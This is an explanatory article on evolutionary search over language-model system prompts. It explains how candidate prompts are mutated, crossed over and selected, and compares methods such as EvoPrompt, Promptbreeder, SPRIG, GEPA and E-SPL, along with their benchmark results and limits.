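# Evolutionary search over system prompts: how it works, where it overfits and what limits it

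## What is a system prompt, and why search for one by evolution?

A system prompt is the standing instruction that a language model receives before any user's request. Evolutionary search is an automatic way to improve it. In each generation, a program scores a set of candidate prompts on tasks with checkable answers, drops the weaker ones and has a language model write variants of the rest. The search changes only the prompt and leaves the model that does the tasks as it was.

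*Prompting best practices*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives a minimal example in which the system prompt is "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python" and the user prompt asks how to sort a list of dictionaries by key. The developer writes the system prompt once and sends it with every request, while the user prompt contains the user's own question. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, Claude treats system text as coming from the application's operator and user text as coming from the end user, and it follows the system text where the two conflict. In an example from *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), the model should refuse a user's request for a picture of Mario and Luigi if the operator has forbidden copyrighted content.

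*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 commercial system prompts from 62 vendors, most leaked or reconstructed, and found that those for chat assistants average 5,630 words. A rough automatic classifier put about 58% of the words in the whole collection under tools and protocols and about 5% under safety policy, so the typical prompt is closer to an operating manual than to a statement of values. Published evolutionary searches tend to produce much shorter prompts, from one word to about a page.

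Much of the research, including many well-known experiments, evolves task instructions, which are slightly different from a system prompt. *SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2024) divides what a model receives into general instructions ("think carefully step by step"), instructions for one kind of task (how to judge whether a sentence is polite) and the single question at hand. The search procedure is the same for system prompts and task instructions, but a text may not work equally well wherever it is placed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models identical rules, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. With 160 rules at once, placement affected compliance in four of the five models, and the better position differed from model to model. In *SCOPE* (2025), an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, solved 32.7% of the GAIA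 benchmark without added guidelines, 41.2% with guidelines in the user prompt and 46.1% with guidelines in the system prompt.

### Why wording changes accuracy

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes the probabilities for each token from all the text so far, including the system prompt. Changing a phrase in the system prompt therefore shifts the probabilities of everything that follows. Each shift is usually small, but small shifts can add up over a long answer.

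The shifts can be large. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates worked examples in the user's message. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The gap between the best and worst character was 18 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 29 for Gemma-2-9B and 46 for GPT-4o. They also examined the internals of models doing a simpler lookup task, and found that good separators directed more of the model's attention, its internal weighting of earlier tokens, to the parts of the examples that mattered. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a mathematical function and uses a Taylor expansion to explain why prompts with the same meaning can lead to different outputs.

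Gaps between the best and worst prompts overstate the likely gain from searching, though. GPT-4o scored 33% with a question mark as separator and 79% with an at sign, but its average over all 30 characters was 69%. A developer starting from an ordinary prompt is probably near the average, so the realistic gain there was about nine points. The same caution applies to the 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, one of several such results that *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects.

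It is also hard to predict which wording will score best. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, an earlier automatic method had reached 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2024) reached 83.9% with a prompt that its search had reduced to "SOLUTION". Wording that lowers scores can also look harmless. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran their evolutionary method in reverse to find instructions that lower scores while still describing the task correctly. The search added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a plain instruction, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the failed responses ended with a literal copy of the answer placeholder instead of an answer.

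In some experiments, changing the system prompt has little measurable effect. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three conditions: no system prompt, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% in all three. This is weak evidence because GPT-5 had so little room to improve, but two small models that scored around 60% showed no significant difference either (their results were too noisy to establish that the prompts were equivalent). Sensitivity to wording seems to depend heavily on the task. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, tested one small model, Qwen3-4B, and found that the choice of system prompt mattered a great deal on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise formatting instructions,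 and very little on AIME.

### The objective

Gao and colleagues write the goal compactly. Let $s$ be a system prompt, $x$ a task drawn from a distribution of tasks $D$, and $y$ an answer that the model samples after receiving both. The model's probabilities over answers are $\pi(\cdot \mid s, x)$. A reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The best system prompt is then

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big].$$

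The goal is to find the prompt that gives the model the highest chance of succeeding at a randomly drawn task in one attempt. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over which task is drawn and which answer the model samples for it. The model appears in the formula only through $\pi$, which stays fixed.

Nobody can compute that expectation, because it runs over every task the model might ever meet and every answer it might give. A search works with an average over $n$ tasks instead:

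$$\hat{r}(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i, y_i).$$

If the budget allows $m$ answers per task, the average is over all $nm$ answers, which reduces sampling noise. Agrawal and colleagues allow any reward from 0 to 1, not just 0 or 1, and cap the total number of attempts the search may make. The cap matters a great deal in practice because scoring each candidate prompt takes at least $n$ attempts, and a single attempt by an agent can involve many calls to a model and its tools.

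### Why evolution suits the problem

If $s$ were a list of numbers, a standard way to improve it would be to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and take a small step in that direction. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because there is nothing halfway between "think carefully" and "check the units".

Researchers have found ways around this. One approach replaces the words of the prompt with tunable numbers, but this requires access to the model's parameters and produces a prompt that no person can read. Others use gradients, or the probabilities the model assigns to each token, to pick better words. However, *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that accepts and returns text, with no access to parameters or gradients and often none to token probabilities.

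An evolutionary algorithm needs only a way to make variants and a score for each. Classical versions alter elements independently, which would soon turn a sentence into nonsense, so Guo and colleagues have a language model rewrite the prompts to keep them coherent. There are too many possible prompts to try them all. Zhang and colleagues build system prompts from 9,000 ready-made components, typically single sentences, and a prompt of 30 such components could take more than $10^{118}$ forms.

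Other methods can also work from scores alone. For example, a program could ask a language model for a thousand prompts and keep the best. Evolutionary search also assumes that good prompts tend to be similar to other good prompts, so varying the current best ones should be more productive than starting afresh. It keeps several of them, ideally different from one another, in case the descendants of one stop improving.

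Reinforcement learning (RL) is the main alternative. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, rather than its prompt. Agrawal and colleagues note that RL typically takes tens of thousands of attempts to fit a new task, and that many developers cannot train the weights of the best models. RL can also be combined with prompt search, as when Gao and colleagues use it to train one model to write prompts for another, whose weights stay fixed.

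### One generation, step by step

Suppose a delivery company has 60 word problems about routes and fuel, with known answers, and splits them at random into three sets of 20. The search starts from the seed prompt "Answer the question."

The solver is the model that attempts the problems. Using the seed prompt, it attempts a handful of problems from the feedback set and gets three wrong. Two of the wrong answers are in kilometres when the problem asked for miles, and in the third the solver stopped halfway through the calculation. Each attempt, together with its scoring, is called a rollout. The proposer, which may be the same model with different instructions, receives the seed prompt and the failures and writes four new versions of the prompt. Rewriting a single parent prompt in this way is called mutation. Crossover combines two or more parents, so it isn't possible while the seed is the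 only parent.

The solver then attempts all 20 problems in the selection set under each of the five prompts, for a total of 100 rollouts. A prompt's fitness is the share of problems the solver gets right under that prompt.

| Candidate | Correct out of 20 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Seed: "Answer the question." | 9 | 45% |
| A: "Work through every step before you give the result." | 12 | 60% |
| B: "Work through every step, then check the unit the question asks for." | 14 | 70% |
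| C: "Answer as an experienced maths teacher." | 9 | 45% |
| D: "Give the result with its unit and nothing else." | 6 | 30% |

The program keeps B, discards the other four prompts, and starts the next generation with B as the parent. The population, meaning the candidate prompts kept at a given time, is a single prompt here. Real searches usually keep more, and Zhang and colleagues kept 9,000.

The proposer never sees the problems in the selection set, which are used only to decide which prompt survives. When the search ends, the company runs the final prompt and the seed on the held-out set, 20 problems that were not used to write or choose any prompt. This test is needed because B beat A by only two problems, which could be luck. A prompt with a true accuracy of 70% will often score 60% or 80% on 20 problems by chance, so keeping the top scorer favours lucky prompts as well as good ones.

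Published methods differ in which of these sets they use and what they call them. Guo and colleagues score prompts on a "development set" and report results on a separate test set. They need no feedback set because their proposer reads no failures. Fernando and colleagues measure fitness on a random batch of 100 training questions. Agrawal and colleagues use all three sets and call the selection set the "Pareto set" or "validation set". They report using most of their rollouts to score candidates on that set, which is also how 100 of the rollouts in the invented case were used.

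Over many generations, the text can change beyond recognition. Agrawal and colleagues evolved the prompt that a question-answering system running on GPT-4.1 Mini uses to write a follow-up search query. The seed was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The evolved version fills most of a page. It explains that the first search usually covers only one of the subjects in the question, warns against paraphrasing the question, and gives the example of a summary about a small parish when the question concerns the whole Madeira archipelago.

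### Origins

The first automatic searches, around 2020, used gradients to choose the words of a prompt, and later ones edited prompts piece by piece. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) had a language model infer candidate instructions from example inputs and outputs, then kept the candidates that scored best. The results matched or beat human-written instructions on all 24 tasks of one benchmark, but repeated rewriting added little after the third round, and they gave up on iterating. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, both from 2023, returned to iteration, using language models to vary populations of task prompts. SPRIG (2024) searched for a single system prompt to serve 42 benchmarks. Since 2025, reflective methods, chiefly GEPA, have had the proposer read a written record of what the solver did and where it went wrong before rewriting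 a prompt. Pryzant and colleagues had already used a language model to summarise errors in 2023, and GEPA combined that kind of diagnosis with an evolving population.

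## How are new prompts made from old ones?

Evolutionary methods differ mainly in what information they give the proposer to write a new prompt. The simplest methods give it only the parent prompts. More recent ones also give it the solver's failed attempts, and sometimes a record of which problems the solver got right with each prompt. This matters because a new prompt can contain only information from that input or from the proposer's training.

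The table compares five methods, four of them already mentioned. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduced the fifth, E-SPL.

| Method | What evolves | Solver | What the proposer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoPrompt (2023) | One task instruction | Alpaca-7B or GPT-3.5 | The parent prompts |
| Promptbreeder (2023) | Two task instructions, plus the instruction for rewriting them | PaLM 2-L | Parents, lists of other prompts, sometimes a correct solution |
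| SPRIG (2024) | A system prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral Nemo or Qwen2.5-7B | Components of existing prompts |
| GEPA (2025) | The prompts inside a multi-step system | Qwen3-8B or GPT-4.1 Mini | A parent, attempts at three tasks, scores and written feedback |
| E-SPL (2026) | A system prompt, while RL also trains the solver's weights | DeepSeek-v3.1 or gpt-oss-120b | Parents, attempts and rewards, and for crossover the scores on each problem |

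### Blind recombination

*Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) prompts a language model with a few parent texts, such as code, sentences or equations, and treats the continuation as their offspring.

In the genetic-algorithm version of EvoPrompt, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 explicit steps to follow. The program picks two parents, favouring those with higher scores, and tells the model to cross them over and then mutate the result. *Connecting Large Language Models with Evolutionary Algorithms Yields Powerful Prompt Optimizers*, a conference poster on the same method, gives an example from sentiment classification. One parent calls the solver "a categorizer" whose mission is to decide whether a text is favourable. The other asks for only a label, negative or positive. The crossover keeps the mission and adds the two labels. The mutation then shortens this to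 a request to determine the sentiment of a sentence and assign one of the labels.

The child no longer includes the instruction to return only the label, which could lower accuracy if the scoring program expects a bare label. Because GPT-3.5 sees no tasks, answers or scores, any drop would show up only when the program tests the child.

The other version of EvoPrompt imitates differential evolution, an algorithm for improving lists of numbers. To make a variant of a solution $\mathbf{x}$, differential evolution takes three other solutions and computes

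$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{a} + F(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{c}),$$

where the number $F$ sets the size of the step. It then builds a trial solution by taking each entry from either $\mathbf{x}$ or $\mathbf{y}$, and keeps the trial in place of $\mathbf{x}$ if it scores better. In EvoPrompt, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are two randomly chosen prompts, $\mathbf{a}$ is the best prompt so far, and $\mathbf{x}$ is the prompt up for replacement.

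In the poster's example, one of the two random prompts is an instruction to categorize a tweet, and the other is an instruction to analyze the sentiment of a sentence. GPT-3.5 lists the parts that differ and mutates only those, changing "tweet" to "review" and "Categorize" to "Analyze". It then adds the new words to the best prompt so far, which is about product reviews, and crosses the result with the prompt that may be replaced. The resulting child prompt is an instruction to analyze each product review and identify whether it is positive or negative.

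Mutating only the differences between two surviving prompts relies on a guess that the wording they share is probably helpful. Guo and colleagues tested this with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, as the solver. Its accuracy at telling subjective sentences from objective ones was 75.6% when GPT-3.5 mutated only the differing parts and 69.9% when GPT-3.5 could mutate everything. Leaving out the best prompt so far gave 69.1%. These figures are averages over three runs, which varied by up to a few points. On a text-simplification task, the same changes lowered the score by half a point or less.

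Blind recombination can produce wording that a person would be unlikely to write. For rating film reviews on a five-step scale, the best prompt for Alpaca-7B began "Have your friend evaluate the movie they had just seen". It scored 52.3%, against 42.9% for a standard human-written instruction. On the same task, starting with the ten worst available prompts instead of the ten best lowered final accuracy by only about two points in the genetic-algorithm version and one in the other.

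However, a blind operator can't respond to the solver's mistakes. If half of the errors came from confusing "okay" with "good", a child prompt would address the confusion only by luck.

### Evolving the mutation instructions

EvoPrompt gives its proposer the same instructions throughout a run. Fernando and colleagues let those instructions evolve too. Each member of Promptbreeder's population is a bundle of two task prompts, which the solver uses one after the other, and a mutation prompt, which is the instruction for rewriting them. If $P$ is a task prompt, $M$ is a mutation prompt and $H$ is an instruction for rewriting mutation prompts, then

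$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M),$$

where the plus sign joins two texts. One mutation prompt asks the model to repeat an instruction without any of its original words, "there's a good chap". $H$ asks it to "summarize and improve the following instruction".

Whenever a bundle reproduces, the program picks one of nine operators at random. The standard one rewrites a single parent. Another ignores the parents, asks the model for "A list of 100 hints" about the problem and keeps the first hint. This lets the search return to the original task if it has drifted. Some operators show the model many prompts at once, such as the current population with near-duplicates removed, or the past best performers in one prompt's line of descent.

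When Fernando and colleagues gave PaLM 2-L such a list with each prompt's score, the model didn't seem to understand the numbers and copied entries from the list, although other researchers had recently found that models could use such scores. When they sorted the prompts from worst to best, the model's new prompt was too similar to the last entry. They got more variety by keeping that order but telling the model, falsely, that the list ran from best to worst.

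One of the nine operators shows the model a worked solution that led the solver to a correct answer, describes it as a friend's, and prompts the model for the instruction the friend had received. Fernando and colleagues call this operator Lamarckian, after the theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. It can turn an approach that the solver found once by chance into a standing instruction. But it uses only successes, so the proposer still gets no information about what went wrong in the failures.

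It's unclear how much Promptbreeder learns about mutating prompts well. A mutation prompt has no score of its own, and it survives if the task prompts in its bundle do well, whether or not it produced them. Removing any of the self-referential parts lowered results in nearly all tests, but the largest benefit came from having the model redescribe the problem in varied ways at the start of the search. That benefit seems to come more from a good starting population than from better mutation.

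The evolved prompts contain mostly general advice. One for the maths problems of GSM8K begins with "Show all your working", followed by instructions to use correct notation, full sentences and neat workings. None of its instructions is about a particular kind of mistake.

### Editing from a stock of components

Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt adapt instructions to one task at a time, whereas SPRIG searches for a system prompt that works across many tasks. Zhang and colleagues built SPRIG's stock of ready-made components from 300 human-written system prompts collected from earlier research, which they sorted into nine categories, including roles, emotions, safety rules and step-by-step reasoning. They then used GPT-4o to expand the collection to 1,000 components per category.

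SPRIG makes new prompts with five kinds of edit and a crossover:

- **Add** inserts a component that GPT-4o suggests.
- **Rephrase** rewords one component.
- **Swap** exchanges the positions of two components.
- **Delete** removes one.
- **Merge** combines two into one.
- **Crossover** takes a random subset of the components of two parents and keeps the child about as long as they are.

Some of these edits are much more precise than a free rewrite. A swap changes only the order, and if deleting one sentence leaves the score unchanged, that sentence probably had little effect.

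Testing every child prompt on all 42 benchmarks would cost too much. Instead, a small language model trained on the scores of earlier prompts ranks the children, and only 100 per generation are tested. On prompts the model had not seen, its ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from actual test scores (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some good children are probably never tested.

During the search, the prompts gained about two or three components on step-by-step reasoning and on behaviour, such as breaking a problem down or restating the question before answering. Role descriptions, such as "you are an AI assistant", appeared less often than expected by chance, although vendors often recommend them. Additions and crossovers were most common early in the search, and rephrasing and swapping were most common later. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the search moves from exploring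 to polishing and that none of the operators is redundant. The counts support the first conclusion better than the second, which would need to be tested by running the search with each operator switched off.

SPRIG is well suited to finding combinations of generally useful instructions. It is unlikely to find a rule such as "dates in this database put the month first", because it draws on a stock of general advice and its operators don't use failed attempts.

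### Reflective mutation

GEPA's proposer does read failed attempts. Agrawal and colleagues designed the method for systems that make several model calls in sequence, each with its own prompt. They call each such step a module. Their question-answering system, for example, searches Wikipedia with the original question, summarises what it finds, writes a second search query, summarises again and answers. One round of reflective mutation goes as follows:

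1. The program picks a parent system from the pool and one module to change, taking the modules in turn.
2. It runs the parent on three tasks from the feedback set and records the module's inputs, reasoning and outputs.
3. A feedback function returns a score for each attempt and a text about what went right or wrong.
4. The proposer reads the module's current prompt along with the records, scores and feedback, and writes a new prompt.
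5. The program runs the child system on the same three tasks. If the average score hasn't risen, it discards the child. Otherwise it adds the child to the pool and tests it on the whole selection set.

The small test in step 5 saves many rollouts. The selection set for the question-answering task has 300 questions, so a rejected child takes six rollouts (three for the parent and three for the child) and an accepted one takes 306. The test is crude, since one extra correct answer is enough to pass. It also favours the child, because the proposer has just read those three tasks and could write a prompt that fits them and little else. Scoring accepted children on the selection set can expose such prompts, because the proposer never reads that set.

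The feedback text carries much more information than a score. For question answering, it lists the relevant documents the system still hasn't found at each stage. For IFBench, the test of precise formatting instructions, it lists which constraints the response met and which it broke. For coding tasks, it can include the compiler's error messages. Agrawal and colleagues tell the proposer to put all "niche and domain specific" facts from this material in the new prompt, since the solver may not have access to them later, and to include any general strategy that worked.

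For example, the one-line seed for the second-query prompt in the previous section doesn't mention that a search has already taken place. The page-long evolved prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini begins with this fact and adds that the new query should find documents the first search missed.

The prompt then gives more specific guidance. For example, if the summary covers a song and the question asks about its album, the query should target the album. The prompt ends by telling the solver to look through the summary for a wider context or another subject, identify what the first search failed to find, and write a focused query about it.

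Rewording the seed would probably never have produced this advice, because nothing in the seed suggests why second searches fail. The feedback suggested the reason by naming the missing documents. The prompt also grew in stages. On a task about keeping personal information from an untrusted model, Agrawal and colleagues trace the best prompt through a chain of ancestors, each adding some detail to the one before.

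Reflection can miss subtle patterns. A proposer that reads three attempts at a time can detect that the solver repeated the question as its search query, but it would have more trouble detecting that the solver chooses answer C slightly too often, which shows up only across hundreds of attempts. It can also misdiagnose a failure and write an unqualified rule based on the wrong cause.

### Merging modules

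GEPA also has an optional crossover called merge. It looks for two strong candidates that share an ancestor, outscore it, and have improved different modules. If one candidate improved the prompt for writing queries and the other improved the prompt for summaries, the merged system takes both new prompts. If both candidates changed the same module, it takes the version from the higher-scoring one. Merge copies whole prompts and doesn't use a model to write new ones.

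Merge therefore can't help when only one system prompt is evolving. Agrawal and colleagues got identical scores with and without it on their two mathematics benchmarks, where the system has only one module. Over all six benchmarks, merge raised the average for GPT-4.1 Mini from 65.2% to 66.4% and lowered it for Qwen3-8B from 54.9% to 52.4%. They suspect that using the same settings for both models triggered merges at the wrong time for Qwen3-8B. They allowed at most five merges per run, so there is little evidence on whether merge helps or hurts.

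### Edits written as diffs

E-SPL applies reflection to a single system prompt while reinforcement learning trains the solver's weights. In each iteration, the solver attempts the same problems several times with each of several system prompts, and the program uses these attempts to update the weights and improve the prompts. E-SPL mutates only the prompt that did best in that iteration.

To mutate a parent prompt, a reference copy of the model first reads the attempts made under that prompt, with their rewards, and writes down lessons. It then proposes a diff, which is a list of edits in the format programmers use to record changes to code. The diff removes rules that didn't help and adds new ones based on the mistakes, and a program applies it to the parent.

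A diff leaves unchanged any text the proposer doesn't mention. A full rewrite can drop instructions, as when EvoPrompt's child prompt lost the instruction to return only a label. This risk grows with the length of the prompt, because there is more to lose in each rewrite. However, the small local edits in a diff may not fix a badly organised prompt.

E-SPL's crossover uses more information than any other operator here. Zhang and colleagues run $M$ prompts on $B$ problems and record the results in a matrix $\Phi$, where $\Phi_{i,b}$ is the performance of prompt $i$ on problem $b$. The proposer receives the strengths shown in the matrix and combines the parents' most useful segments.

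For example, prompt 1 might solve a geometry problem in all four attempts and a counting problem in only one of four, while prompt 2 does the reverse. Their averages are the same, so the averages alone give an operator no basis for choosing one passage over another. With the full matrix, the proposer can look for the geometry advice in prompt 1 and the counting advice in prompt 2. It still has to guess which sentences made the difference, because each score in the matrix is for a whole prompt.

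The rules that E-SPL found for DeepSeek-v3.1 are much more technical than Promptbreeder's exam-paper advice. One is to try Möbius inversion, a technique from number theory, for sums over pairs of integers with no common factor. Another covers which terms to keep when expanding a certain kind of generating function. DeepSeek-v3.1 had presumably learned this mathematics already, and the search selected what was worth including in the prompt for competition problems. The contribution of the diffs or the guided crossover to E-SPL's results is hard to judge because the best results also depend on training the weights.

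### Do written lessons work like gradients?

Researchers sometimes describe reflective rewriting as gradient descent in words. In ordinary training, the chain rule is used to compute the gradient for each weight by working backward from the error at the output. In the textual version, a model explains how an answer should change to get a better evaluation, then how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, and then rewrites the prompt. Some software packages extend this method to whole systems of prompts.

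In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the process behaves as the gradient analogy predicts. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three datasets: GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (arithmetic with invented operators). A standard run rewrote the prompt ten times, each time using feedback on three of 30 training questions. They didn't test evolutionary methods, but this rewriting step is close to GEPA's reflective mutation.

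One experiment replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones, for example by adding a random whole number between −10 and 10 to each answer in the arithmetic task. If the feedback worked like a gradient, this should have pushed the prompt in the wrong direction and lowered accuracy on the test questions. Accuracy did not drop significantly on any of the three datasets. Removing the answers altogether did lower accuracy on Web of Lies when each new prompt replaced the old one without a check on a validation set.

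They then extended training to 100 iterations, or ten passes through the 30 questions. A model trained by gradient descent on so little data would normally keep improving on the training questions, eventually by memorising them, but accuracy on those questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. Training on consistently wrong labels also failed to produce prompts that got Claude to give the wrong answers.

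The evidence against the analogy is good but limited. The wrong-label comparison used 30 runs per condition, which gave it about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, and it could easily have missed a small one. The conditions that checked prompts on a validation set had only five runs each, and that chance was 12%. The 100-iteration experiment also used five runs per dataset, and all the results come from one model.

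Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that rewriting mostly adds advice about how to approach the task, such as reasoning in steps or keeping answers short, and rarely adds anything learned from a particular question. Wrong answers would then do little harm, because the proposer's input still shows what the tasks look like and how the solver approaches them.

Inaccurate feedback can still produce a useful rule, as it did for one successful Web of Lies prompt. Claude often answered "unknown" instead of solving the puzzle, which is occasionally correct but usually wrong. In this run, a second model wrote feedback without access to the true answers. Its feedback marked a set of "unknown" answers as wrong and stated that all three characters told the truth, although the status of one was impossible to determine. The next step generalised this error into a claim that these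 puzzles always have definite answers, and an order never to accept "unknown" too early was added to the prompt. The claim was false, but the order raised accuracy because it stopped Claude from giving up. Runs with accurate feedback tended to produce a milder and more truthful instruction, which Claude often didn't follow.

Reading the attempts can still help. Without feedback, asking Claude to rephrase the prompt while keeping its meaning gave no significant improvement over the starting prompt on any dataset, but asking it to improve the prompt helped on the science questions and the arithmetic. Gradient-style feedback did better still on the arithmetic, and also on Web of Lies when there was no validation step. Rephrasing without feedback was the weakest operator on these tasks, which fits the general move towards reflection since 2023.

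The wrong-label result may not extend to tasks where the feedback contains facts that the solver needs. If GEPA's proposer were given an incorrect list of the documents the system had missed, it could well write a bad rule about second searches, and E-SPL's rules are too technical to count as general advice about format. None of these studies repeated the wrong-label experiment on such tasks, so this is a guess.

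Another experiment by Melcer and colleagues suggests that the process is closer to mutation and selection than to gradient descent, at least for Web of Lies. They had Claude write between one and five new prompts at each step, and replaced the old prompt only if the best new one beat it on the validation set. The final prompts were significantly better than without validation when there were five candidates, but not when there was only one, even though the check could still reject a harmful change. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having several chances to find a good prompt. In most of their other comparisons, however, adding a validation step brought no significant improvement.

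## Which prompts survive, and why does that choice matter?

Even with a good proposer, each generation leaves more prompts than the search can try to improve, so the program has to decide which prompts stay in the population and which of those become parents of the next variants. These decisions are separate, since a prompt may stay in the population for a whole run without the proposer ever rewriting it. Such a prompt matters only as a candidate for the final answer.

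The delivery company's search kept only prompt B and rewrote only that prompt. Most published methods keep more than one prompt, and they differ in how strongly they favour the highest-scoring one.

### Rules that use the average score

The genetic-algorithm version of EvoPrompt treats survival and parenthood differently. For survival, a population of $N$ prompts produces $N$ children, and the program keeps the best $N$ of the combined $2N$. For parenthood, Guo and colleagues use fitness-proportional choice, also called a roulette wheel. A prompt with score $s_i$ becomes a parent with probability

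$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j}.$$

A prompt that scores 60% is therefore twice as likely to become a parent as one that scores 30%. But after a few rounds of keeping the top $N$, the survivors' scores tend to be close together, so selection with the wheel is almost uniformly random. For example, a prompt that scores 50% is only 1.11 times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 45%.

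This may be why the method of choosing parents made so little difference in their tests. On five-point film ratings with Alpaca-7B, roulette-wheel selection scored 49.9%, tournament selection 49.7% and random selection 48.7%. Repeated runs of the same method varied by 0.6 to 1 point. On text simplification, all three methods scored within 0.15 points of each other.

In the differential-evolution version, each child competes only with the prompt it would replace. A weak prompt therefore stays until its own child scores higher, even if many other prompts in the population are better. That should preserve more variety than keeping the top $N$ prompts.

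Promptbreeder makes both decisions with one contest, called a binary tournament. The program draws two members of the population, compares their fitness, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. A win by one question counts as much as a win by forty. Fitness is measured on random batches of questions. Using the same small set every time would have made the contests less noisy, but Fernando and colleagues thought the resulting prompts might generalise less well.

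Two other rules favor high-scoring prompts more strongly. Greedy search always rewrites the prompt with the highest score so far. Beam search keeps several of the highest-scoring prompts, often four, and rewrites those.

### Choosing parents task by task

All of these rules reduce a prompt to one number, and an average can hide a rare ability. Suppose three prompts have each attempted the same four tasks, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

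| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

Selecting the top two prompts keeps A and B but discards C, the only one that solves task 4. B survives even though A solves every task that B does. C would also lose a binary tournament against either A or B.

GEPA instead looks for prompts that lead on at least one task. The name of the rule comes from the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option matches or beats on every count. The formula in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), which uses the same rule, makes it precise. Let $s_i(z)$ be the score of prompt $i$ on task $z$ of the selection set $V$. The leaders on that task are

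$$F_z = \Big\{\, i : s_i(z) = \max_{\ell} s_\ell(z) \,\Big\}.$$

One prompt dominates another if it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Dominated prompts get a weight of zero. Every other prompt gets a weight $w_i$ equal to the number of tasks on which it has the top score or ties for it, and becomes the next parent with probability $w_i / \sum_\ell w_\ell$.

In the example, A and B tie for the lead on tasks 1 and 2, A leads alone on task 3, and C leads alone on task 4. A dominates B, so B drops out. A has a weight of 3 and C has a weight of 1, so their probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4.

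C would be a terrible prompt to deploy, and GEPA wouldn't return it, because it returns the prompt with the best average. But C is worth keeping as a parent because its text may contain an instruction that task 4 requires. If the proposer rewrites C and the child, D, solves tasks 1 and 4, then D dominates C and replaces it. The next parent is then A with probability 3/5 or D with probability 2/5. After another rewrite or two, D's descendants might have a higher average than A's.

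A rising average often hides the loss of tasks an agent could previously solve. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four evolutionary methods with GPT-5.4 on customer-service tasks in banking and on coding tasks. They evolved agent harnesses, meaning the prompts, tools and sometimes the source code around a model, so their results may not carry over fully to prompts alone. All sixteen evolved agents could solve some tasks that the original agent never solved in eight attempts, but all sixteen also lost some tasks that the original could solve. In one banking run, average success rose by 5.2 points while the agent lost ten tasks out of 97.

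### How greedy search stalls

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's rule against greedy and beam search, using Qwen3-8B and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The four benchmarks were HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles), IFBench, HoVer (finding the evidence for or against a claim) and PUPA (keeping personal information from an untrusted model). These are scores on held-out tasks:

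| Parent choice | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed prompts) | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 | |
| Greedy | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 | +6.05 |
| Beam search, top four | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 | +5.11 |
| Pareto | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 | +12.44 |

The Pareto rule gained about twice as much as greedy or beam search. Its lead over greedy search on HotpotQA is only 12 questions out of 300, which could be chance, but the Pareto rule came first on all four benchmarks. The one-point difference between greedy and beam search is too small to rank them.

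One plot shows a greedy run that stalled. Its first child prompt was an improvement, so the search kept rewriting that child, but none of the rewrites beat it before the budget ran out. The Pareto run spread its attempts over several branches and found a better prompt with the same budget.

Greedy search gets stuck like this because some improvements take two steps. A child prompt that solves a new kind of task but fails on two kinds its parent solved has a lower average score than its parent, so greedy search never rewrites it, even if the next rewrite would have fixed those failures. The leader may also have scored well on the selection set partly by luck, in which case a better child can fail to overtake it. Beam search helps little if the top four prompts are closely related and fail on the same tasks.

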